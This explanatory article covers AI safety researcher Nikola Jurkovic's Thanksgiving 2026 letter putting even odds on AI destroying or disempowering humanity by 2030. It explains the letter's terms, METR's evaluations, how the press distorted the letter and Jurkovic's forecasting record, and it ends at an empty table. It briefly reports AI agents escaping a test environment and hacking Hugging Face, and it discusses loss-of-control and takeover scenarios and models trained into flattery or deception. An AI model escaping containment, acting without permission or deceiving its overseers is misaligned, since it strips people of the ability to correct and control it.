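# Nikola Jurkovic's Thanksgiving 2026 letter warning of an AI crisis in 2027

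## The letter and its author

On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic posted an open letter to his family on X, titled "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and measures how fast those abilities grow. He warned that 2027 could bring an event far more disruptive than COVID. He also wrote that unless people deliberately slow AI down, there is about a 50% chance that humanity will be destroyed, or lose the power to decide its own future, by the end of 2030. He advised families to keep two weeks of food and water at home, plus some cash.

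The letter includes both a forecast about human survival and a tip about drinking water. They rest on different evidence, and a reader can easily accept one and reject the other, so it helps to separate the letter's claims before judging any of them.

### What Jurkovic posted

In Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), the Indian news agency ANI described the letter as an article on X, the site's format for long texts. No full copy has turned up outside X, so what follows relies on journalists who quoted and summarised it. The fullest account in English is Faisal's *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (2026), which the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan published two days after Thanksgiving. A day earlier, RT en Español's *La aterradora carta de un especialista de IA a su familia* (2026) included several sentences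 of the letter in Spanish. RT is a Russian state broadcaster, which is a reason for care, but its report agrees with Faisal's on almost every point of substance. One small difference is that Faisal says Jurkovic wrote to his family, while RT says he wrote to his family and friends.

In the letter's most personal line, which both reports include, Jurkovic wrote that this was the first Thanksgiving when he wasn't sure of reaching the next one. He gave a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, a milder forecast than the line suggests on its own.

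### The claims, one by one

In the list below, "quoted" marks points for which Faisal printed Jurkovic's own English words, and "paraphrase" marks points known only from a reporter's summary.

Odds:

1. "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", the chance that by the end of 2030 humanity will have been "destroyed or disempowered" is "similar to that of a coin toss". (Quoted, with the joining words changed.)
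2. There is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people cannot celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an AI system out of human control has taken over or because something has badly disrupted everyday life. (Paraphrase.)

Predictions:

3. The coming year could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID". (The comparison is quoted, the rest is paraphrase.)
4. AI systems could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027. Without strict global rules, systems that improve themselves could then keep accelerating beyond human control. (Paraphrase.)
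5. AI-assisted hacking has so far done mostly financial damage. Next year could be worse, with mass casualties a possibility. (Paraphrase.)
6. Most of today's jobs could disappear within a decade, leaving a majority of the world unemployed. (Paraphrase.)
7. Plans for education, a career or starting a family could come apart within one to five years. (Paraphrase.)

Dangers:

8. An AI system escapes control and breaks into critical infrastructure. (Paraphrase.)
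9. People with bad intentions use AI to help build biological weapons. (Paraphrase.)
10. Political and business leaders hand too much decision-making to machines. (Paraphrase.)

Household advice:

11. Keep about two weeks' worth of food and water at home. (Paraphrase.)
12. Hold some physical cash in case online banking stops working. (Paraphrase.)

Political requests:

13. Governments should agree strict international rules that slow the AI race and give the world time to evaluate the risks. (Paraphrase.)
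14. Readers should raise the matter with their political representatives. (Paraphrase.)
15. Scientists, engineers, economists and philosophers should work on AI safety. (Paraphrase. In Faisal's summary Jurkovic asks readers to encourage such people; in RT's he asks the specialists themselves to devote their careers to it.)

Only one complete sentence and one comparison are available in Jurkovic's own words, so the exact phrasing of the rest is less reliable. For instance, both reporters wrote that most jobs "could" vanish, but "could" may be Jurkovic's word or a journalist's caution. The numbers are more reliable, since a reporter has less room to change "5 to 20 per cent" than to change the tone. Faisal also reported that Jurkovic presented the figures as his own assessments, not as established probabilities.

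### The terms he used

Most of the difficulty in the letter sits in the coin-toss sentence, which leans on several bits of jargon.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A model that counted two years ago may not count now. Jurkovic wants to slow down the few companies that train the strongest general-purpose models, not uses of AI such as software that sorts a bank's customer emails.

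A "slowdown" is a deliberate, substantial reduction in the pace of that work. A chip shortage that delayed new models would not count, because nobody would have chosen it, and neither would a company's decision to hold back a launch for two weeks, because the delay is too short. Jurkovic's 50 per cent estimate assumes that no slowdown happens, and neither Faisal nor RT reports his estimate for the case where one does. The summary "Researcher gives humanity a 50 per cent chance" omits that assumption, and so leaves out the reason for his appeal.

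Humanity would be "disempowered" if it survived but no longer decided its own future. People might be fed, housed and even comfortable while AI systems made every important decision and nobody could overrule them. The coin toss covers disempowerment and outright destruction together, and the sentence gives no separate odds for either. RT en Español translated the word as humanity ceding control, which is narrower than the English because people can also lose power without agreeing to give it up.

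Jurkovic's probability is a personal one, a measure of how strongly he believes that something will happen. An insurer can work out the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can do the same for planets that built very powerful AI. Personal probabilities can still be tested if a forecaster gives many of them, by checking whether the things called 20 per cent likely happened about a fifth of the time. But a single forecast about 2030 has no dataset behind it, and another well-informed person can look at the same facts and give 2 per cent without making an arithmetical mistake.

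In his claim about 2027, "superhuman AI" means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. An AI that beats every mathematician but bungles a week of ordinary office work would not qualify. The date matters so much to people in this field because of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. At present human researchers still set much of the pace, because they choose the experiments, check the results and need sleep. As models take over more of those steps, the time from one generation to the next could shrink, while the people meant to test each generation still work at human speed. His fear of systems accelerating out of reach depends on this loop continuing, but it could stall if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if there are too few computers to run the experiments.

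"Loss of control" means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. METR gives two conditions for it on its mission page: the systems are broadly more capable than people, and they pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Capability alone would not be enough, because owners would still control a very capable system that reliably did what they asked. METR's staff doubt that good behaviour is easy to achieve, and warn that superficial training can produce flattery or deception instead. They also think loss of control could happen without anybody wanting it, because decision-makers might fail to see the danger, or might see it but fail to agree on what to do.

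In discussions of biological weapons risk, "uplift" is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with that person's chance without it. If a chatbot repeats information from a library book, the uplift may be close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming.

### Nikola Jurkovic

Jurkovic is a Member of Technical Staff at METR. His staff page, METR's *Nikola Jurkovic*, lists his work as "eval execution, threat modeling, and AI forecasting" and mentions a Harvard degree in Artificial Intelligence and Society. Eval execution means running tests of what a model can do. Threat modelling means working out, step by step, how a system could cause serious harm and what capabilities it would need at each step.

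Jurkovic's job at METR, testing frontier models and forecasting their progress, gives him better grounds than most people have for a view on how capable AI might be in 2027. The job description includes nothing about labour markets, emergency planning or how payment systems fail, so his post is not much of a reason to think he is right about those subjects, though he may well be.

Jurkovic was worried about AI before he wrote the letter. Since April 2024 he has kept a page of short notes, *nikola's Shortform*, on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. In a longer essay there, *Mourning a life without AI*, he wrote that he would probably never buy another pair of winter boots, partly because he lives somewhere warm and partly because he doubted that the world as we know it would last more than a decade. According to Faisal, he has acknowledged that he sees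 higher risks than many of his peers do. His coin-toss estimate therefore shouldn't be taken as the average view among people who do this work.

### METR

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and its staff pronounce it "meter". It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions, to learn "whether their developers are on track to lose control of them". Its research began with capabilities, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, METR has also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions.

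METR's best-known finding is about the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR's *Why donate?* reports that this length doubled roughly every seven months over six years, which is about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a METR pilot study of whether AI agents could start operating without permission inside the companies that build them.

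METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money was for developing methods of assessing how well frontier systems act as autonomous agents, and for helping the companies and governments that run such tests. Later supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant.

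A suspicious reader could see two opposing incentives in that arrangement. METR has some reason not to offend the companies, because it needs access to their models, and some reason to keep its donors worried about AI, because it needs their support. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it can't remove. It has also produced a result that did nothing to increase excitement about AI. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

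Jurkovic does not appear to be speaking for METR in the letter. He addressed it to his relatives, published it through his own social media and called the numbers his own. METR openly shares the underlying worry but gives neither a date nor odds. Its staff write that AI will "probably" be able to do most of what humans can do "at some point", and that it is "hard to predict exactly when or how" a loss of control could happen. Getting from those statements to even odds by 2030 takes several further judgements, which are Jurkovic's own. Someone who completely trusts METR's measurements can still think his odds are far too high.

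A small edit to METR's page helps explain why someone who works there might feel that time is short. The page used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes among the things AI would someday be able to do. METR has removed that item, explaining in a footnote that AI systems can now do it.

### The autumn of 2026

The letter followed months in which warnings about AI had spread beyond specialist forums. Jurkovic cited break-ins at several companies that year that had involved AI systems. In the second week of September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long thread on X. By TechSpot's dates, he had spent three years at OpenAI and about two months at Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic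 replied by putting the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Insiders had shared such estimates for years, calling them "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the panic that followed when millions of people learned of this. Also in September, a United Nations scientific panel published a brief on AI escaping human control, and in October, Faisal noted, around 400 scientists called for an international oversight body. Three weeks before the letter, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, even as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing down.

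Jurkovic also wasn't the first person in the field to write home about his fears. In April, an employee of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving had shared *A personal letter on transformative AI*, addressed to family and friends and written for people new to the arguments. Coxon's thread had a different audience. Within days, Forlini (2026) pointed out in Fortune, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, that Coxon had not told anyone what to do about the risk. Eleven weeks later, Jurkovic did suggest actions, ranging from calling a politician to filling some water bottles.

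## How the letter was reported and received

Jurkovic posted the letter on a Thursday. By the following Monday, newspapers and websites, most of them Indian, had covered it in at least six languages. Many readers probably saw only a headline about COVID, and some of those headlines go well beyond what his quoted words support.

### The first four days

The earliest report found is Akila News' *વૈશ્વિક ટેક જગત…* (2026), which the Gujarati news site published at 4:38 pm Indian time on 27 November, early morning in America. Akila News published a second story, *AI સુરક્ષા સંશોધકની સનસનાટીભરી ચેતવણી* (2026), within an hour and a half. RT en Español reported on the letter that evening, and Deccan Chronicle ran the ANI wire report the next morning.

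The Hindi daily Dainik Jagran published *एआई हो रहा बेकाबू* (2026) on the afternoon of the 28th, and its sister paper, Punjabi Jagran, published a near-translation, *ਏਆਈ ਹੋ ਰਿਹਾ ਬੇਕਾਬੂ!* (2026), nine minutes later. Akila News published two more stories that evening, *AI સુરક્ષા અને માનવજાતના…* (2026) and *AI વિકાસની ગતિ પર સંશોધકની ચેતવણી* (2026), and Faisal published his account in Paktechstan the same day. The Marathi paper Daily Kesari published *एआयमुळे पुढील वर्षी…* (2026) on the 30th.

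The table below gives the headlines in English, shortened where they run long. Times are Indian.

| Outlet | Date | Headline in English | Kept | Dropped, added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akila News | 27 Nov, 4:38 pm | Devastation and disruption bigger than COVID possible in 2027 | Slowdown condition; both sets of odds; the odds as his own estimate | Added "devastation"; AI "could" surpass humans became "will" |
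| Akila News | 27 Nov, 6:01 pm | A disaster bigger than COVID will come in 2027 | Three dangers; household advice; a caveat about the figures | "Could" became "will"; dropped the 50 per cent; garbled the 5 to 20 per cent |
| RT en Español | 27 Nov, 9:03 pm | The terrifying letter from an AI specialist to his family | Slowdown condition; the COVID phrase; political requests; a link to the letter | Dropped the 5 to 20 per cent and the caveat about personal estimates |
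| Deccan Chronicle (ANI) | 28 Nov, 6:58 am | "AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns" | In the headline: the number, the year and the single researcher | In the headline: no slowdown condition, no mention of disempowerment |
| Jagran | 28 Nov, 4:25 pm | AI getting out of control, experts warn of a crisis bigger than corona in 2027 | Three dangers; food, water and cash | Dropped all the odds and the political requests; one researcher became "experts" |
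| Punjabi Jagran | 28 Nov, 4:34 pm | The same, in Punjabi | The same | The same |
| Akila News | 28 Nov, 6:32 pm | AI could cause more deaths than corona in 2027 | Slowdown condition; the 50 per cent | "Disruptive" became "deaths"; dropped the 5 to 20 per cent |
| Faisal (Paktechstan) | 28 Nov | "Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030 Without a Slowdown" | Nearly everything | In the headline: "survival" stands in for "destroyed or disempowered" |
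| Akila News | 28 Nov, 11:15 pm | Debate over a forecast of a crisis bigger than COVID in 2027 | The caveat; the call for global rules; household advice | Dropped both sets of odds |
| Daily Kesari | 30 Nov | Because of AI, a crisis even bigger than corona next year | In the headline: the comparison and the year | In the headline: no "could" |

Breitbart, the right-wing American site, also covered the letter. It said Americans may not live to the next Thanksgiving and described METR as aligned with Anthropic.

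RT en Español's report links to the original post on X, so it is the shortest route to the letter for anyone who has seen only one of these headlines. The letter's title, "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones", is also distinctive enough to search for. Without the original, Faisal's article is the closest substitute in English, though its text reflects the letter better than its headline does.

### How "more disruptive" became "more deaths"

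Akila News ran the strongest headline in the table on the evening of 28 November, saying that AI could cause more deaths than corona in 2027. But Jurkovic's quoted phrase was "much more disruptive than COVID". Faisal quotes it in English, and RT en Español quotes it in Spanish with the same meaning.

Disruption and death toll are different measures. If bank cards, payment apps and mobile networks failed across a continent for two months, the failure could disrupt more people's lives than the lockdowns did and still kill far fewer people than the virus.

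Jurkovic raised the possibility of mass casualties in 2027 in connection with AI-assisted hacking. None of the reports attributes a casualty figure to him. The phrase "mass casualties" doesn't imply a number on the scale of a pandemic, since emergency services use it for train crashes and casualties include the injured.

Over about 26 hours, reporters merged two of Jurkovic's statements, one with a comparison to COVID and another about deaths, without having to invent anything. Akila News first kept the Gujarati word for disruption but put "devastation" in front of it. Its second story replaced both words with "disaster" and mentioned large-scale loss of life further down the page. The next afternoon, Jagran used "crisis" in its headline and reported in the text that mass deaths were possible in 2027. Two hours later, a headline about deaths appeared, and its writer had drawn on both statements.

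Akila's third story seems likely to share a source text with Jagran's, though it may have drawn on Jagran's story directly. Both include the fourteen days of supplies, the "three big dangers" and much the same remark by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both also spell Jurkovic's surname with a Y, while Akila's stories of the previous day had used a J.

Akila News also reported in its third story that the World Health Organization had recorded more than 7.1 million COVID deaths, and that scientists think the true number may exceed 20 million. For the headline to come true, AI would have to cause more deaths in 2027 alone than COVID did over several years. That means more than 7.1 million deaths by the recorded count, an average of about 19,500 a day, or more than 20 million by the higher estimate, about 55,000 a day.

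The deaths would also have to depend on AI. If a group released a virus it could have built just as easily without a chatbot, those deaths would not count. Among the dangers Jurkovic listed, an engineered disease that spread between people, a hostile AI takeover, or a very long failure of power and water in several large countries could conceivably kill on that scale. This year's break-ins at companies mostly cost money and came nowhere near that scale.

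Jurkovic's closest published estimate is the 5 to 20 per cent chance that people can't celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. It doesn't give the odds of a death toll, because it also includes severe outages in December that kill hardly anyone.

Less than five hours after the headline about deaths, Akila News published a much calmer version, and both articles were available on the site that Saturday evening. The new headline again referred to a "crisis", and the article explained that all the fears and figures were Jurkovic's personal estimates, not established scientific findings.

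### Other changes between the letter and the headlines

The Deccan Chronicle headline leaves out the slowdown condition on the coin toss, which is the most consequential omission in the coverage. A quick way to check any headline about the letter for this condition is to look for "unless" or "without". Faisal's headline includes the condition, but "coin toss on survival" sounds like even odds of extinction alone, rather than of extinction or disempowerment.

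The second Akila News story made a worse error with the 5 to 20 per cent figure. It turned the chance of something happening to nearly everyone into a share of the population, and made the outcome much milder. It reported that 5 to 20 per cent of people might be left without a vacation by the end of 2027. Akila's first story, published 83 minutes earlier, had the figure right.

Reports differed on whom Jurkovic's line about Thanksgiving referred to. In RT en Español's translation, he isn't sure that "we" will make it to the next one. Faisal took "we" to mean Jurkovic's family, and Breitbart made it Americans in general. Akila News's second story said Jurkovic was unsure whether he himself would live to see the next disaster, apparently because a word for "holiday" had been dropped.

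News outlets also got dates wrong. RT en Español opened with a global crisis that AI could set off in 2027, and listed mass job losses and human extinction among its consequences. The letter gives a period of a decade for the job losses and the end of 2030 for the even chance of extinction. Even Akila's careful fourth story misstated a date. In Faisal's paraphrase, Jurkovic thinks AI could surpass the smartest humans "as early as 2027", which means that 2027 is the earliest plausible year, but Akila News changed this to the beginning of 2027.

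Jagran credited the warning to "experts" in the headline, the summary and the picture caption, though one man wrote the letter. Further down, the article quotes Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. The plural may have come from these quotations, but neither mentions 2027, COVID or storing food.

Some of the mistakes came from haste. The Hindi article said that corona could become a bigger threat than AI in 2027, reversing the comparison, and that people might use biological weapons to make biological weapons. Punjabi Jagran corrected both errors in its story nine minutes later but kept the plural "experts".

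### Which reports count as separate evidence

The agreement among the ten reports is not strong evidence that they are accurate, because they don't come from ten journalists who each read the letter. The two Jagran stories are effectively the same story. Daily Kesari may share a source with them, since all three introduce Jurkovic as having taken part in safety testing of OpenAI's GPT-5, a description that neither Faisal nor RT uses.

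The Breitbart and Paktechstan articles also overlap. Several sentences in Faisal's article nearly match sentences in Breitbart's. One writer may have worked from the other, or both may have worked from a third text. No common source has been found, though the ANI wire story is a reasonable candidate. Deccan Chronicle published it on the morning of the 28th, with tags that include a United Nations AI panel and global AI governance, and both subjects come up near the end of Faisal's article. This only hints at a connection, because any journalist looking for context that week might have used the same material. Until somebody finds the link, it is safer to treat Breitbart and Paktechstan as a single source.

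The main claims don't depend on that witness alone. RT en Español published the coin-toss sentence, including the slowdown condition, a day before Faisal did. Akila News gave the 5 to 20 per cent range in its first story, also a day before Faisal. The two reports differ so much in language and emphasis that neither looks copied from the other, so the evidence that the letter contained the numbers and the condition is fairly strong.

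Apart from RT, no large international news organisation appears to have covered the letter in its first nine days. Indian coverage may be wider than the reports here suggest, since English-language dailies there often carry ANI's stories. Large newsrooms were already covering the subject. ABC News had run a story on the speed of Anthropic's development in early November, and The New York Times published an article on household plans for AI emergencies five days before the letter. That article was widely shared, and Palfrey (2026), in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?*, described a pile of emails from friends and family forwarding it to him.

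The lack of coverage by a big outlet matters because one might have interviewed Jurkovic and obtained a comment from METR. The accounts by Faisal, RT, Akila and the two Jagran papers contain neither. Nobody seems to have asked him how a slowdown would change his odds, or how he would divide the 50 per cent between extinction and loss of power.

### The audience, compared with Coxon's

Jagran reported that the letter had 809,000 views by Friday, a day after Jurkovic posted it. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so fewer people must have read the long article to the end.

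Forlini reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September had more than 150 million views two days later. That is about 185 times as many as Jurkovic's letter had after about one day. Halving Coxon's figure to account for the longer period still leaves it more than 90 times as high.

Some replies to Coxon drew bigger audiences than Jurkovic's letter did on its first day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), was the colleague who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. His post had 40.2 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the reactions. A reply from Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, had about 2 million, and one from Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had 506,000, fewer than the letter.

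Forlini gave several reasons for Coxon's reach. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which gave the public a concrete case of AI going rogue. People were already worried about data centres and jobs. Coxon also sounded sure of himself, and a senior person at Anthropic quickly agreed with him in public. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argued that people had become scared enough to believe an old message.

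Jurkovic's letter spread much less widely than Coxon's message, and the differences between the two may help explain why. Public fear can't explain it unless that fear had faded a great deal in the eleven weeks between them. Coxon had just quit his job, and he accused two named companies of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger backed him within about an hour and a half, and Coxon was on CNN by the next night. Jurkovic kept his job, wrote to his family on a public holiday and, in the available reports, accused no company by name. No well-known colleague is known to have backed him publicly, and he is not known to have given a round of television interviews.

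### Replies and criticisms

Very little reaction to the letter can be found. The coverage includes no reply from a named AI researcher, a METR colleague or a well-known sceptic. A post with 809,000 views will certainly have drawn comments on X, but journalists don't seem to have reported any. The silence from METR's staff doesn't show whether they agree, disagree or just don't want to comment on a colleague's personal letter.

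The first and third Akila News stories mention disagreement among experts under their headlines, but name no one who disagrees. Jagran's section on what other experts say consists of the general remarks by Bengio and Hinton. Faisal writes that the warning echoes other prominent voices, and cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. But Hinton had already called 10 per cent a reasonable estimate on the BBC in September, as Zeteo noted, so he can't have been responding to Jurkovic. His estimate is also much lower than Jurkovic's 50 per cent over four years, even allowing for Jurkovic's inclusion of disempowerment.

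The only direct criticism in the coverage is in the first Akila News story, which adds in brackets after the 50 per cent figure that this is the researcher's own estimate and that the letter contains no solid facts to support it. This is the most reasonable form of the charge of alarmism, and Jurkovic seems to concede the first point, since he presented the odds as personal assessments. He did cite real incidents, the AI-assisted break-ins at companies, which support his claim that AI can already help with hacking. Those incidents alone can't justify a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, and whether other evidence can is a question for the discussion of the odds.

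Coxon had faced harsher criticism of this kind. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Forlini complained that he offered no documents, no examples and no proposals that regulators could act on. Some of these complaints apply less to Jurkovic, who named particular dangers and made specific requests. But nothing in the reports suggests that he offered new evidence from inside an AI company, so anyone who wanted proof from Coxon would want it from him too.

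Part of the alarm came from editors. RT en Español added the word "terrifying", illustrated the story with an AI-generated picture and filed it under "end of the world". Akila's headlines described a worldwide uproar, which is hard to reconcile with 809,000 views and no replies from named experts. But Jurkovic wrote the Thanksgiving line himself, and it is as frightening as anything the editors added.

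Breitbart described METR as aligned with Anthropic, which raises a different suspicion, that the letter serves an AI company's interests. METR relies on Anthropic and other companies for access to their models, but it takes no money from them. Jurkovic's call for a slowdown doesn't settle the question, because a slowdown would constrain Anthropic, but Anthropic's chief executive has also called for slowing down. Supporting the charge would require evidence that Anthropic influenced the letter, and none has surfaced.

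A broader suspicion is that warnings of doom are a kind of advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Coxon denied in his thread that the fear was a marketing stunt. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of everyone surviving. Zeteo's writers were unconvinced and asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the company's planned stock-market listing brought in billions. Palfrey found it a little weird that many of the people telling the public to worry are building the technology.

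This criticism fits Jurkovic less well than it fits Anthropic's staff. METR tests other organisations' models and has none of its own to sell. Its need for donations might give it a motive to publish alarming findings itself, but Jurkovic published the letter under his own name.

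## The author's earlier forecasts

Nobody can check the letter's 50-50 forecast before the end of 2030, but Jurkovic has published dated forecasts about AI since at least December 2024, and the dates for several have passed. He has been roughly right about how quickly AI systems would improve, though his dates were often some months early. His predictions about how governments and the public would react have been less accurate.

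### Dates that moved back and forth

In December 2024 Jurkovic posted *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* on LessWrong. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system able to do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. His median forecast for its arrival was the end of 2027, meaning that he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. The post was mainly career advice for people worried about AI, but it also sketched what he expected each year, which readers can now check against events.

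Two years before that, in a 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum (now in *All of Nikola's Comments + Replies*), he used a much later date, reasoning from a 50% chance of AGI by 2045. He may have borrowed that number for the sake of argument. His median forecasts since then are below.

| When he gave it | What he was forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AGI | End of 2027 |
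| Around January 2025 | Superintelligence, allowing for treaties, pauses, sabotage and war | Mid-2029 |
| April 2025 | A "superhuman coder" (explained below) | 2028 |
| 12 February 2026 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| 13 November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody slows AI down | Perhaps early 2028 |
| 17 November 2026 | AGI, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | Around the end of 2027 |

Jurkovic's dates changed partly because the question changed. The mid-2029 date allowed for wars and treaties that might delay superintelligence, while the dates in the November 2026 letter assume no deliberate slowdown, which makes them earlier.

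In February 2026, Jurkovic pushed his AGI forecast back two years, saying that his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and that AI progress had affected the real world less than he expected. Nine months later, in a note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he returned to the end of 2027. His main reason was METR's new report on how fast Anthropic was developing AI. In a sequel that same week, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), he called the report substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. He posted the Thanksgiving letter nine days after changing his forecast.

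Jurkovic's two-year shift rests mainly on one report, from his own employer, which suggests that the date could move again, though a forecaster should change his mind when the evidence changes. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of that month's revisions looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously". That description fits Jurkovic's revision, although Mowshowitz wasn't writing about him.

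Jurkovic has also declined to bet on his dates. A reader of the December 2024 post offered him a bet on superintelligence, but he wasn't sure that people would be alive afterwards or that money and contracts would still mean anything. That is a reasonable objection, but it leaves his published predictions as the only test of his judgement.

### How METR measures task length

Much of this forecasting relies on METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete. METR's staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A stricter version uses an 80 per cent success rate.

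A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. An agent with that horizon may finish such a task in ten minutes, and it fails about half of them. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which a lot of office work lacks, so the horizon isn't the length of time for which an AI could replace an employee.

Jurkovic and about two dozen others co-wrote *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 paper that introduced the time-horizon measure. That August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the 210-day rate and more than sixfold at the 135-day rate.

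### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027. Jurkovic didn't write the scenario, but he and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote its *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which contains much of the research behind the scenario's dates.

Jurkovic and his co-authors tried to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a version of the forecast on the AI Alignment Forum, defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. This is a lower bar than AGI, since a superhuman coder might be very bad at other work, such as running a meeting.

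They used two methods. The simpler one, called time-horizon extension, works roughly like this:

1. Start with the longest tasks that the best AI can complete at 80 per cent reliability.
2. Guess how long those tasks must become before the AI counts as a superhuman coder.
3. Count the doublings in between.
4. Work out how long those doublings will take, allowing for the chance that they get shorter and that AI speeds up its own development.
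5. Repeat the calculation many times with different guesses, to get a spread of dates.

The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with RE-Bench, a METR test in which AI agents attempt research engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would get about as good as possible on the test, then added time for the ways a real job is harder. In a real job, for example, an agent has to work with very large codebases and often gets no quick feedback on its work.

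Finally, each forecaster used judgement to adjust the results for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates. The bottom row below shows the overall medians, which FutureSearch's head, Schwarz, reported in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. The brackets show 80 per cent ranges, meaning a forecaster saw a one-in-five chance of the true date falling outside them.

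| Forecast, April 2025 | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | None |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |

Even Jurkovic's overall median was a year later than the date in the scenario's title. The scenario described the year its writers thought most likely, and a long tail of later possibilities made their medians later.

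Jurkovic's forecast was also the earliest in every row where the three differ. Faisal didn't say where or when Jurkovic acknowledged seeing higher risks than many of his peers, and the original remark hasn't been found. The table shows that he expected powerful AI sooner than the people he worked with, but not whether he thought it more dangerous.

### The dispute over the growth curve

In June 2025 a critic who had worked through the model's code published a long attack on it, objecting mainly to the shape of the growth curve.

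In the plain version of the time-horizon method, every doubling takes the same time. In a faster version, to which Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes a finite amount of time. If the first doubling takes T months, all of them together take T ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10T. With a first doubling of four and a half months, roughly the 2025 pace, AI could complete tasks of any length after 45 months.

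The starting point also matters much less on the faster curve. If AI can now handle 15-minute tasks and a superhuman coder must handle month-long ones (about 167 working hours), getting there takes about 42 months at a steady pace and about 28 on the faster curve. If today's AI can handle only 15-second tasks, which are 60 times shorter, getting there takes about 27 months longer at the steady pace but only eight months longer on the faster curve. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of curve than on METR's data.

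The AI 2027 team justified the curve by arguing that an AI that could do everything a human can would have no upper limit on the length of the tasks it could complete, so the horizon must shoot upwards at some point. That seems right, but the bend could come before the superhuman coder or long after it.

The team also agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't closely represent the model's typical output, and they dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, about the gap between companies' internal and public models. They accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the second method. In May, Lifland had already moved his model medians to 2029 and 2030, about two years later than before. The published table has no revised figures for Jurkovic.

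The doubling time has since kept falling. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), by then using a new model, cut their estimates from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. This decline fits the faster curve, but it also fits a single jump to a quicker trend in 2024, and a few years of data aren't enough to tell which happened.

### Hits and misses by late 2026

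The table sets the main predictions in Jurkovic's December 2024 post, and in his forecasts for 2025, beside what happened.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
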